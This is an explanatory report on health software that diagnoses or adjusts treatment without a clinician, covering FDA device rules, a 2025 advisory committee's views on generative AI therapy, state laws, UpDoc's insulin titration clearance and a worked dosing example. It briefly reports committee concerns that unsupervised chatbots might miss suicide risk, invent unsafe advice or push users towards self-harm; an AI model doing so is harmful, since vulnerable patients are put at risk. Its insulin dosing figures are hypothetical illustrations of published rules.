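# Health Software That Diagnoses and Adjusts Treatment Without a Clinician: Risk Controls and When a Human Must Step In

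## What self-adjusting health software is and who oversees it

Self-adjusting health software changes the diagnosis or treatment it gives a person according to that person's answers, behaviour or measurements. Examples include some insulin systems, which raise or lower the dose as glucose readings come in, and some apps that deliver psychological therapy. Denecke, May and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Assessing the Potential Risks of Digital Therapeutics (DTX)* that people use these products both with and without a health professional watching. Researchers have done little work on the harms.

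Ruth, a hypothetical user, has felt low since the spring and has downloaded an app that offers to treat depression. On a Sunday evening the app gives her the PHQ-9, a nine-question self-report depression scale scored from 0 to 27, whose last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. She scores 14, down from 16 two weeks earlier. The app has also recorded that she opened four written exercises in between and finished one. From this it estimates that she has moderate depression, perhaps easing, and struggles with the exercises. Then it chooses a treatment step. It could repeat the written work, which trains her to question gloomy thoughts, or switch to behavioural activation, in which a person schedules small rewarding activities and rates her mood afterwards. It switches, and at the end of a ten-minute session Ruth plans a walk with a neighbour on Wednesday. On Wednesday night the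 app asks whether the walk happened and how she felt, and a fortnight later it gives her the PHQ-9 again. It uses her answers to update its estimate and choose the next step.

Engineers call this a closed loop because the measured effect of a treatment automatically sets the next dose or step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has experience with closed loops that act on the body. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, says that autonomous mental health devices may need to be handled differently. This makes sense because a glucose sensor reports every few minutes on the quantity that insulin is supposed to change, while Ruth's app relies on a questionnaire about the past two weeks, and the illness itself may affect the answers. A drop in the score from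 16 to 14 is also small enough that a good weekend could explain it.

### Kinds of adjustment, kinds of oversight

The switch in Ruth's treatment could have happened in different ways. In the simplest case, the developers wrote a rule before release that offers behavioural activation to any user who finishes fewer than half the written exercises in two weeks. Everyone with Ruth's record gets the same step, and a tester can check every branch before the app goes on sale.

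A more elaborate app learns settings for each user. It might start Ruth on a standard schedule and gradually learn that she answers morning prompts and ignores evening ones, or that her mood ratings rise more after time with other people. Everybody has the same program, but what it does also depends on numbers stored in each user's profile, so another user with scores identical to Ruth's may get something else. Nobody can test every possible profile, but developers can set limits that no profile may cross, such as a minimum frequency for questions about suicidal thoughts.

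The developer can also change the underlying model for all users at once, by retraining it on new data or by swapping in a newer large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that produces conversation. Ruth's treatment may then change even though nothing about her has. The maker of a regulated device can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan lists changes of this kind that the maker may later make without a new application. If an algorithm adapts, the FDA would look at how specifically the plan describes the changes, what limits it sets on automatic updates, and how the maker will track performance and tell users.

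LLMs don't fit neatly into these categories. Even after the maker freezes a model, its replies depend on everything Ruth has typed so far. It adjusts to her without a written rule or a setting that anyone can inspect.

Apps like this also differ in how much a clinician (a licensed health professional) oversees them. With a clinician in the loop, the app proposes the switch and a nurse or psychologist approves it before it reaches Ruth. With a clinician on the loop, the switch takes effect at once, and the clinician can reverse it if they are monitoring a dashboard. With no clinician, only Ruth is in a position to spot a mistake. Software is autonomous when it makes and carries out a clinical decision that no clinician approved first, so the last two arrangements both count. Regulators have begun to draw finer distinctions, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes a range from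 only giving information to fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

A doctor can prescribe an app and never look at it again, so a prescription does not determine how much oversight the app gets. In the first scenario the FDA presented to its advisers in November 2025, a patient uses a prescribed LLM therapist independently at home.

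### When software is a medical device

Whether anyone must review Ruth's app before she can download it depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from this definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA judges intent by outward evidence such as the maker's claims, the product's design and how it is distributed. Two apps that share most of their code can have different legal standing if one maker advertises a treatment for depression and the other advertises help with stress.

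The second app would probably count as a "general wellness" product. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, sets out the agency's current policy, which covers products that are intended only for wellness and pose a low risk to users and others. A product can qualify if it claims to manage stress, or claims that tracking sleep and exercise as part of a healthy lifestyle may help someone live well with anxiety, but not if it claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or to hold them to the rules on review before sale and adverse event reporting. It warns that being covered by the policy is not evidence that a product is safe or effective.

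A maker who wants to keep a product in the wellness category has some reason to weaken its escalation, the software's decision to stop handling a matter alone and bring in a human or an emergency service. In a passage about products that estimate bodily measurements, the FDA allows a wellness product to suggest that seeing a professional may help, provided the message names no disease, gives no clinical threshold and is not part of ongoing monitoring to manage a condition. If the FDA applied the same conditions to questionnaires, a product that gave the PHQ-9 every two weeks and sent an alert when the score worsened would be hard to fit in the wellness category.

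The FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some software that meets the definition of a device, because it considers the risk low. The agency's example is an app that offers a coping "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis when their anxiety rises. Other devices fall into Class I, II or III, with stricter controls for higher risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices can be sold without prior review. Makers of low- to moderate-risk devices usually file a 510(k) notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If no such product exists, the maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA will probably attach special controls written for that type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

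A device on any of these routes can be prescription-only or over the counter (OTC), meaning sold directly to consumers. It is prescription-only if people can use it safely only under a licensed practitioner's supervision. To sell it OTC, the maker has to show the FDA that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber, which may mean usability tests with lay users and special labelling. Moving a cleared product from prescription to OTC would probably take a new submission, since instructions that suffice for a professional may not suffice for Ruth. *FDA Perspective*, by FDA official Scott (2025), lists nine digital treatments for psychiatric conditions, one of which, an attention treatment for adults called EndeavorOTC, is an OTC product. The regulation for the depression, anxiety and insomnia programs on the list covers only prescription devices, so an OTC version of Ruth's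 app would need another legal basis, most likely De Novo.

An AI device can pass review before sale without evidence that it improves patient outcomes. Researchers found that makers had evaluated only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices for patient outcomes, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). That figure may not apply to therapy apps. Most AI devices are used in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Trials of digital psychiatric treatments, by contrast, typically compare the product with a sham version because so many psychiatric patients improve on placebo.

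### Hazards and controls

Device makers base their safety work on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard, and harm as injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk control makes the harm less likely or less severe. Under the standard, safer design is the first choice, followed by protective mechanisms and then warnings. This order matters for an app with no clinician because a warning helps only if Ruth reads it, understands it and is well enough to act on it.

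Scott applied this scheme to therapy by generative AI. For a missed crisis, the slides gave a crisis escalation plan and a module that automatically detects and manages emergencies as example controls. The controls column contained only a question mark for misidentified medical symptoms and for inadequate therapeutic content, which includes both poor adjustment and unrecognised worsening. Here is the scheme for Ruth's app, with plausible controls where Scott gave only a question mark.

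| Hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm | Possible risk controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | An underactive thyroid is causing Ruth's low mood, and the app treats her for depression | The thyroid disease goes untreated and gets worse | Admit only people whom a clinician has diagnosed; ask about physical symptoms and recent blood tests |
| Harmful adjustment | The app takes unfinished exercises as a sign of boredom and sets harder ones | Ruth fails at more tasks, feels worse and abandons treatment | Cap the size and speed of changes; go back a step after a worse score |
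| Missed emergency | Ruth hints at suicide in words that the detector does not catch, and the session carries on | Self-harm or death | Ask directly and regularly; show the 988 crisis line at all times; alert a human |
| Unnoticed worsening | Her score creeps up over three months, never by enough at once to trigger a response | Severe depression, self-harm | Compare each score with the first one; treat missed check-ins as a warning sign |

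Existing rules cover only part of this table. For the prescription-only therapy programs, the FDA's special controls require clinical data, software testing and labelling to address ineffective treatment that leads to worsening, software failures that delay access, and user error. The listed risks do not include a missed emergency or a wrong diagnosis, presumably because the agency expected a clinician to have made the diagnosis and to still be seeing the patient. Software that works without a clinician has to both diagnose and monitor the patient.

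A hazard table also includes only the risks that the people filling it in think of. Denecke and colleagues described an insomnia app, approved for reimbursement in Germany, that asks patients to keep a diary on their phones every morning and evening. Its list of adverse effects did not mention that light from the screen might disturb sleep.

### What the FDA has authorised

No generative AI product for a mental health condition was on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on September 29, 2026, when Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations for *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* Moen writes for a company that publishes its own app, but anyone can repeat the check. The list's September update covered only decisions made by June 29, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, and the FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive, since the agency compiles it from AI-related terms in public summaries.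 Still, nothing since then suggests that the FDA has authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In early November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency was still planning its policy on generative AI in devices and had received hundreds of comments.

No chatbot is authorised to diagnose a mental disorder, but the FDA has authorised other AI devices for mental health uses. In *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, Moen (2026) found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list of authorised devices, and the FDA's own briefing counts autism among mental illnesses. These aids give a clinician a statistical estimate and leave the diagnosis to the clinician. The FDA was therefore wrong when it told its advisers in November 2025 that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had then authorised was for mental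 health uses, and others often make the same mistake.

The digital psychiatric treatments the agency has allowed onto the market are narrower than Ruth's app and mostly assume that a clinician is involved. Rejoyn treats symptoms of major depression in people who already take an antidepressant. Motivista, which the FDA cleared in July 2026, is a prescription smartphone program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) describes it as an adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care. App stores also offer tens of thousands of mental health apps, most of them wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed.

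Views on how much independence such software should have fall roughly into four camps. Some people hold that a clinician must be responsible for every patient. Others would let software adjust treatment only within a clinician's plan. A third camp thinks software can qualify for independence in stages, and a fourth thinks people should be able to get the software without a prescription. They disagree on five questions: whether the software learns the right thing from users' responses, whether treatment works without human support, whether software can diagnose and recognise danger on its own, whether an alarm reaches a human in time and makes care safer when it does, and whether a system that keeps changing stays within the limits its makers tested.

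## The view that a clinician must answer for every patient

People who hold the first of these views accept Ruth using an app, but only if a licensed professional has examined her, knows how she is doing and is responsible if the treatment goes wrong. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) puts this most plainly. Brooke Trainum, its senior director of practice policy, told the FDA's outside advisers on November 6, 2025 that "AI tools require human oversight" and that the public should have no access to tools whose risk is too high. The transcript of that day, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), also shows that speakers from two consumer groups, Public Citizen and the National Center for Health Research, came to similar conclusions, mainly because they thought the evidence was poor.

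Low mood has many causes, and a depression questionnaire cannot identify which one is responsible. Wayne Goodman, who chairs the psychiatry department at Baylor College of Medicine, wanted a thyroid test and an account of the patient's drinking and drug use before anyone prescribed software for depression. No biological marker confirms depression, so a clinician diagnoses it partly by ruling out other causes. "There are a lot of rule-ins and rule-outs," Goodman told the committee. Even if Ruth's app asks about blood tests, somebody still has to order them.

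A patient in danger may also say nothing about it. Philip Rutherford of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing pointed out that someone can tell the software everything is great while their face and voice show otherwise. Rutherford wanted software that analyses voices and faces, but the point equally supports seeing a person. Diana Zuckerman, a former therapist who is president of the National Center for Health Research, said that the risk of suicide rises when a depressed patient starts to improve. If so, Ruth's drop from 16 to 14 doesn't justify monitoring her less closely. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist at Cedars-Sinai, said that an unsupervised chatbot doesn't call 911, so "it's just on the patient to seek help".

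Zuckerman also doubted that warnings would work on someone who has refused a human therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built the therapy chatbot Therabot, said that its name and robot avatar constantly remind users what they are talking to. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, replied that people stop noticing such reminders and start treating the program as a person. He asked whether regulators should instead keep algorithms away from tasks that "belong in the province of humans". Jacobson answered that therapy depends on some bond between patient and therapist, even when the therapist is software. If he is right, warnings meant to reduce users' trust in the program could also make the treatment less effective.

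Another concern is who answers for mistakes. When Goodman refers a patient, it is usually to a therapist Goodman knows and trusts to get in touch if things go badly. Goodman would want the same from software. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, noted that regulators rely on doctors to report harm from drugs and devices, and asked who would report harm from a chatbot with millions of users and no doctor. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen feared that a company could use an FDA authorisation as a defence when injured users sought compensation. The APA's position is a little awkward because it wants clinicians to oversee the tools but developers to carry more of the liability.

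These arguments support different amounts of clinician involvement. The need to rule out other illnesses is a reason to involve a clinician at the start of treatment, and perhaps again if treatment fails. The risk of hidden crises is a reason to keep someone available throughout. Accountability requires a responsible party, but that could be a company. None of the three arguments shows that a clinician must approve each change of exercise.

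### The test of "competent human intervention"

In September 1987 the FDA tried to build a policy on this idea. Its draft policy on computer products sorted medical software partly by whether a capable person could intervene before the software's output affected the patient. As Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023) explain in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, makers did not have to register a product or notify the agency before sale if the product left room for competent human intervention. Makers of software that excluded such intervention had to notify the FDA first. Watson and Chapman helped develop the agency's software policy before they moved to industry, and a maker of prescription apps paid for their article.

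A 1989 draft repeated the test in more detail. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996), the draft said the agency would not actively regulate certain software "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". The draft gave the example of a clinician who uses judgement and experience to check and interpret the output. Ruth's app would have failed this test because nobody checks the switch to behavioural activation before she gets it. Software that failed faced FDA review but was not prohibited, so the policy is a weak precedent for anyone who wants a ban.

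By 1996 the FDA had found the test hard to apply. Some makers had wrongly relied on it to sell accessories for regulated devices without telling the agency. More seriously, software had become so complex that the FDA often couldn't tell whether practitioners understood it well enough to notice a significant error. LLMs make this problem worse because a reviewing psychologist has no written rule to check.

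The FDA withdrew the draft and gave official notice in January 2005. According to the agency's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011), it had decided that medical software was too varied for a single policy and that regulation should depend mainly on the risk to the patient if a device fails.

The law on clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients, still reflects this view. Such software can fall outside the definition of a device, and so outside FDA oversight, if it meets four criteria. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the software isn't the main ground for a diagnosis or treatment decision. The FDA's current reading of the criteria dates from January 6, 2026 and replaces a 2022 version that critics thought too restrictive, according to Covington's *5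 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device, according to a summary of the guidance by the training provider CITI Program.

### What the FDA's advisers concluded in November 2025

The committee that heard Trainum, Zuckerman and Abrams advises the FDA, but its advice isn't binding. The committee's eleven members included three psychiatrists, a psychologist and a computer scientist. The chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to generative AI devices for diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness, which left out general-purpose chatbots. The FDA then presented hypothetical products with progressively less human involvement before turning to younger patients.

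The FDA's (2025) discussion questions began with a patient diagnosed with major depression by a clinician. The patient is sometimes tearful under growing stress and has consistently refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The clinician prescribes an LLM program that imitates a conversation with a human therapist and is used alone at home. The program is meant for adults aged 22 or over who are not in therapy. Goodman immediately asked whether the clinician would still be involved, and an FDA official said yes.

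Committee members thought this product could shorten waits, reach people with no therapist nearby and spot patients who need more care. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the official minutes, also lists the risks they saw. The software might miss signs of harm, invent unsafe advice, repeat the same bias across large numbers of patients or encourage overuse. Its performance might also drift over time.

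Before the first session, a clinician should evaluate the patient fully, checking for substance use and metabolic disease, and agree on a plan in case symptoms get worse, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Committee members also suggested a one-tap button for reaching human help. They wanted trials to compare the software with something better than a waiting list, include patients with other illnesses, measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and count the dangers the software missed. In their view, testing should begin under a clinician's supervision. After release, the maker should watch for drift and overuse, and patients and clinicians should be able to report harm.

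Next the agency asked about selling the same program over the counter to people already diagnosed with major depression. The committee saw a significantly higher risk and would consider the product only for mild cases. Goodman suggested a PHQ-9 score below 10, which would exclude Ruth, who scored 14, but wasn't sure that a self-reported score could guarantee that a case was mild. The maker would have to show that the program works as well unsupervised as it does with a clinician involved. It would also need a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis, a way to keep other people from using the program, a clear route to human help, and long-term safety data, by which Dorsey meant years of data on thousands of people. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, suggested that the clinician who made the diagnosis could set up the program.

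In the next version, the program also makes the diagnosis, with no clinician involved. It is for people like Ruth, who have symptoms of depression but no diagnosis. The committee judged the risk substantially greater because the program would have to rule out other illnesses, assess severity and detect suicidal thinking. According to the FDA's minutes, members agreed that the AI systems of the time could not do these things reliably. Any future product would need close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, validated ways of ruling out other conditions, extensive randomised trials, and a mechanism that stops treatment or calls in a human when the program is uncertain or the risk is high.

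Members disagreed about how hard this would be. Joyce Ho, the computer scientist, thought a randomised trial showing that software diagnosed as well as people do would probably be enough, and mentioned a company that had presented data on detecting depression from the voice. Goodman, whose research on bipolar depression combines facial expression, speech, activity and sleep, wanted more than one study and would not claim to diagnose accurately even with all of those sensors. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist at Mental Health America, noted that therapists with master's degrees already diagnose depression without ruling out medical causes. But they usually work alongside a psychiatrist or a primary care doctor, and Jackson wanted a device to have similar layers of assessment built in.

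For adults, the committee considered the riskiest program to be one that diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness in people who have never seen a clinician about it. A program that covers more conditions has more ways to be wrong and more chances to miss a second illness. The committee asked for a very high standard of evidence, several layers of assessment, validated biological or behavioural markers drawn from more than one kind of data, and long research before release. Jackson spoke of ten years of data and many trials, and compared the product to pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that Americans can buy without a prescription but only if they show a pharmacist identification.

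So the committee set a high bar for autonomous treatment of adults but did not rule it out. It is less clear how much this should encourage developers. Several members said the over-the-counter scenarios made them nervous, and Dorsey said that diagnosis and treatment by software "sounds a lot like the practice of medicine". FDA officials and Bhatt kept asking what evidence would change members' minds, so some of the conditions are answers to that question more than signs of support. The agency's two summaries also differ in tone. The summary issued within a day describes greater comfort with mild symptoms and more concern about moderate to severe depression, while the later minutes describe all three over-the-counter versions as significantly riskier than the prescription product.

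The final question concerned patients aged 21 and under, whom the FDA counts as children or adolescents. Even for the prescription product, members wanted continuous oversight by a clinician who receives data from the program, a design suited to each stage of development, limits on use, and large paediatric trials involving specialists in child mental health. Maddox objected to the word "independently" in the scenario because of doubts that adolescents could use such a device safely by themselves. Liran was less worried as long as a clinician prescribed and monitored it, and proposed a daily limit, perhaps 20 minutes, after which the program would lock. Members were very uncomfortable with over-the-counter or autonomous use in this group, and Bhatt described the committee as speechless. Abrams had asked that no child or adolescent use autonomous therapy software for serious mental illness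 until trials had shown it to be safe and effective in adults, and thought it might never be suitable for children.

### Laws that require a human

US states license therapists, and in 2025 the legislatures of two states used this authority to restrict AI therapy without waiting for that evidence.

Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The Act forbids any person or company to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and for support such as keeping notes, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.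 The Act does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

This is stricter than what the APA asked of the FDA. An LLM version of Ruth's app probably couldn't deliver her ten-minute session in Illinois even if a psychologist had approved every step, because the software would still be holding the conversation.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, targets developers more directly. A company may not offer an AI system programmed to do what would count as professional mental or behavioural health care if a person did it, or claim that its system can provide such care. Clinicians may use AI for administrative tasks but not to treat patients directly. Developers face a civil penalty of up to $15,000.

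Other states regulate chatbots without requiring a clinician. Utah's House Bill 452, also from 2025, allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human, and restricts what suppliers can do with users' data. Two later California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Assembly Bill 489 bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their advice. Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing social conversation, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Such a referral still leaves the user to contact the service, which was Liran's complaint.

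The European Union requires human oversight in a looser sense. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risk and autonomy. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as most software that guides diagnosis or treatment must be.

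Article 14 does not require the overseer to be a clinician or to approve each decision, so a clinician on the loop could satisfy it. The Act fits less well with an app that Ruth downloads herself, because it requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it but exempts individuals who use AI for personal purposes. The manufacturer would presumably have to build the oversight into the product or provide the overseer.

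None of this applies to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties for these devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment set an earlier date, December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients. The date for devices may matter less because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

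### Patients who have no clinician

The main objection to this view is that a rule requiring a clinician protects only people who can get one. The FDA introduced its questions to the committee by saying that the US has a mental health crisis and too few providers. Jackson described someone who becomes tearful at one in the morning in Texas, where callers to a crisis line may have to wait. Software for people with milder symptoms could free appointments for those who are more ill. Rutherford argued that "something is better than nothing with appropriate controls". Andrew Trister, chief medical officer of the health technology company Verily, added that software has a much easier standard to meet if the alternative is no care than if it must outperform a human.

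Zuckerman accepted that many people can't afford therapy but denied that anything is better than nothing, since a chatbot can push a user towards self-harm. Abrams asked why people with such serious diagnoses were refusing standard care, and thought it irresponsible even to suggest filling the gap with software. Abrams's objection is a fair response to the FDA's first scenario, in which the patient has a clinician and turns therapy down, but it applies less to someone who wants a therapist and can't find one. Software also won't reach everyone whom clinicians miss. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA's committee that parts of rural Montana with very high suicide rates also have poor access to the technology.

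Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, worried that if the software reaches people, it will create a divided system in which the affluent see a professional and "those without resources are directed to bots". The committee took up this concern in its conclusions on the program for several conditions and in those on young people.

The worry applies whether a state bans therapy software or permits it. A ban without funding for more clinicians leaves poorer residents on the waiting list or with general-purpose chatbots, which many people already use for emotional support without a clinician's supervision. If a state permits the software, insurers and health systems gain a cheaper alternative to hiring clinicians, and poorer patients would probably be the first to get it. The committee's conditions on trials, diagnosis and monitoring could make the software safer for whoever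 uses it, but they don't determine which patients are offered a clinician instead.

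## The view that software may adjust treatment only within a clinician's plan

A clinician who had to approve every change to Ruth's exercises would have little time for anyone else. People who hold the second view want the clinician to make the important decisions in advance. The clinician examines the patient, chooses the treatment, and sets a target, limits and stopping rules. The software adjusts the treatment within those limits and returns the patient to the clinician when a stopping rule applies. The software is still autonomous, because no clinician sees a particular change before it takes effect, but a clinician has approved the rule behind the change.

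The clearest example is UpDoc, a phone app that adjusts insulin for people with type 2 diabetes. Its chief executive, the physician Sharif Vakili, insists that it isn't an "AI doctor". DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that he wants a physician to create the treatment plan and direct the software to carry it out. In UpDoc's launch announcement (2026), Vakili compared this to engineers handing work to coding agents.

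Insulin dosing suits this arrangement well. In type 2 diabetes, the body makes too little insulin or responds to it poorly, so glucose builds up in the blood. Patients who need insulin usually start with a basal insulin, a longer-acting kind that keeps glucose steady between meals and overnight. The right dose varies a lot from person to person, so clinicians start low and titrate, raising the dose in small steps until glucose reaches the target. *Type 2 Diabetes* (Marrison, Bragg and Tran, 2026) allows a step every two or three days. But clinicians typically make these changes at clinic visits three to six months apart, according to *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). Many patients therefore spend months on a dose that they and their clinicians know is too low.

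### What the FDA cleared

The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, as a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes three parts: a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application that contains a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service".

In the portal, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the glucose target. The clinician also sets instructions for non-emergency cases of high or low glucose and related symptoms. Patients then report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took. They can talk or type to the app or fill in fields, and can also connect a glucose meter or a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body. The conversation component collects this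 information and delivers the new instructions, while the cloud application computes the dose from the clinician's settings.

According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, the size of a dose change depends on how far glucose is from the target and how intensive a plan the clinician has prescribed. Unless the clinician sets a different limit, a single change can't raise or lower the dose by more than 20%. The software can lower the dose every day but can raise it only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. This difference makes sense because too much insulin can make someone collapse within hours, while a few more days of slightly high glucose do little damage.

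If the software has to cut the dose repeatedly, it triggers a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or locking. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It records only whether symptoms are present and doesn't interpret them. The lock will sometimes interrupt treatment over a trivial headache, but the software never has to judge whether a new symptom is serious.

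In its June 2026 announcement, UpDoc called the product the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing LLMs, and the law firm Steptoe repeated the description in July. The FDA's decision summary and the company's summary both describe voice and chat, but neither names the technology behind them or uses the term "large language model". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several LLMs, including GPT-4. Despite its title, the article acknowledges that the June announcement might concern a newer clearance than the one from December. The public record therefore doesn't show whether or how the FDA examined an LLM.

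It does show that the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc's authorised change plan requires the logic to stay that way. Innolitics points out that the main danger from an LLM in such a design is that it passes on the wrong facts. Even a correct dosing rule gives the wrong dose if the patient reports a reading of 64 and the software records 164.

UpDoc reached the market without a clinical study. The company tested the software and its security, and had patients and clinicians try the critical tasks. Otherwise it relied on UpDoc's similarity to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator, as the 510(k) route allows. The two differ in ways that could matter. D-Nav raises doses no more than once a week, takes readings from a keypad or a linked meter, and doesn't record symptoms. The FDA still found them substantially equivalent, and placed UpDoc in a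 class of drug dose calculators that falls under a regulation originally about lung function.

### The trial behind UpDoc

UpDoc grew out of a randomised trial at four Stanford primary care clinics between March 2021 and December 2022. Nayak and colleagues recruited adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily basal insulin. Half received an Amazon Alexa smart speaker running software the researchers had written. Their clinician first chose a starting dose, a target range for fasting glucose and a titration rule. Every day the patient spent about two minutes telling the speaker their glucose reading and recent insulin use, and it replied with the dose to take. The other half got a speaker that reminded them to fill in a log, while their clinicians adjusted insulin as usual.

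After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients using the dosing software had reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of the 16 under usual care. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the software. It was more than 56 days under usual care, because fewer than half of those patients reached the right dose before the trial ended. Average fasting glucose fell by about 46 mg/dL with the software and rose by 23 mg/dL under usual care.

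The software followed published titration rules, so it probably helped by adjusting doses far more often, an average of 7.3 times per patient against 1.6 without it. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes professional 1.3 times on average. Episodes of low glucose (hypoglycaemia) were about as common with the software as without it, 11 against 10, even though more frequent dose increases could have caused more of them. None were severe, and the software responded to all 11 by reducing the dose.

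The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. The researchers randomised 39 people, but seven never completed enrolment and are not in the results. Patients reported most of the data themselves. Reported adherence to insulin was 83% with the software and 50% without, but some patients under usual care may have taken their insulin without logging it. The usual-care group also got worse, which makes the software look better than it might against well-run usual care. Vakili, a co-author, later ran the company. The trial tested fixed rules on Alexa, so it provides no evidence about how reliably an LLM collects readings.

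Clinicians changed the plans of 4 of the 16 patients within eight weeks, which suggests that a plan can't simply be set once and that someone has to keep checking the portal. Three of the changes were to settings such as the target range and the maximum dose, and the fourth was a direct dose increase.

Other trials are encouraging but have similar weaknesses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials and found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia or other serious harm. In the largest success it describes, software adjusted insulin for hospital patients in China about as well as senior endocrinologists did. That trial lasted five days, and doctors reviewed the software's recommendations and accepted 98.9% of them.

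### Two weeks of titration

The rules such software follows are simple enough to apply on paper. The American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards, as reproduced in *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2*, suggest starting at 10 units of insulin a day and adding 2 units every three days until fasting glucose reaches the target. After hypoglycaemia, the clinician looks for a cause and, if there is no clear one, lowers the dose by 10 to 20%. The association's *Insulin Intensification in Type 2 Diabetes* (2024) gives the same two-unit step for patients who adjust their own insulin, so patients already do this without software. The association is an investor in UpDoc.

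The standards recommend prompt re-evaluation when a patient shows signs of taking too much basal insulin. One such sign is a daily dose above roughly 0.5 units per kilogram of body weight, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. A clinician could reasonably use this threshold as the point at which the software must stop and call the clinician, although it isn't a maximum dose.

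Martin, a hypothetical patient, weighs 80 kg and injects 38 units of basal insulin every evening. His doctor sets a fasting target of 80 to 130 mg/dL and a cap of 40 units. The software averages three morning readings and adds 2 units if the average is above 130. If any reading is below 70 and has no clear cause, it cuts the dose by 10% that evening and starts a new three-day count. If an increase would take the dose above 40 units, the software leaves the dose unchanged and alerts the doctor.

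| Days | Fasting readings (mg/dL) | Result | Next evening dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 158, 163, 156 | Average 159: add 2 units | 40 units |
| 4–5 | 131, 64 | Low reading on day 5: cut 10%, restart the count | 36 units |
| 6–8 | 142, 149, 147 | Average 146: add 2 units | 38 units |
| 9–11 | 144, 139, 146 | Average 143: add 2 units | 40 units |
| 12–14 | 141, 138, 144 | Average 141: rule gives 42 units, above the cap | Stay at 40 units and call the doctor |

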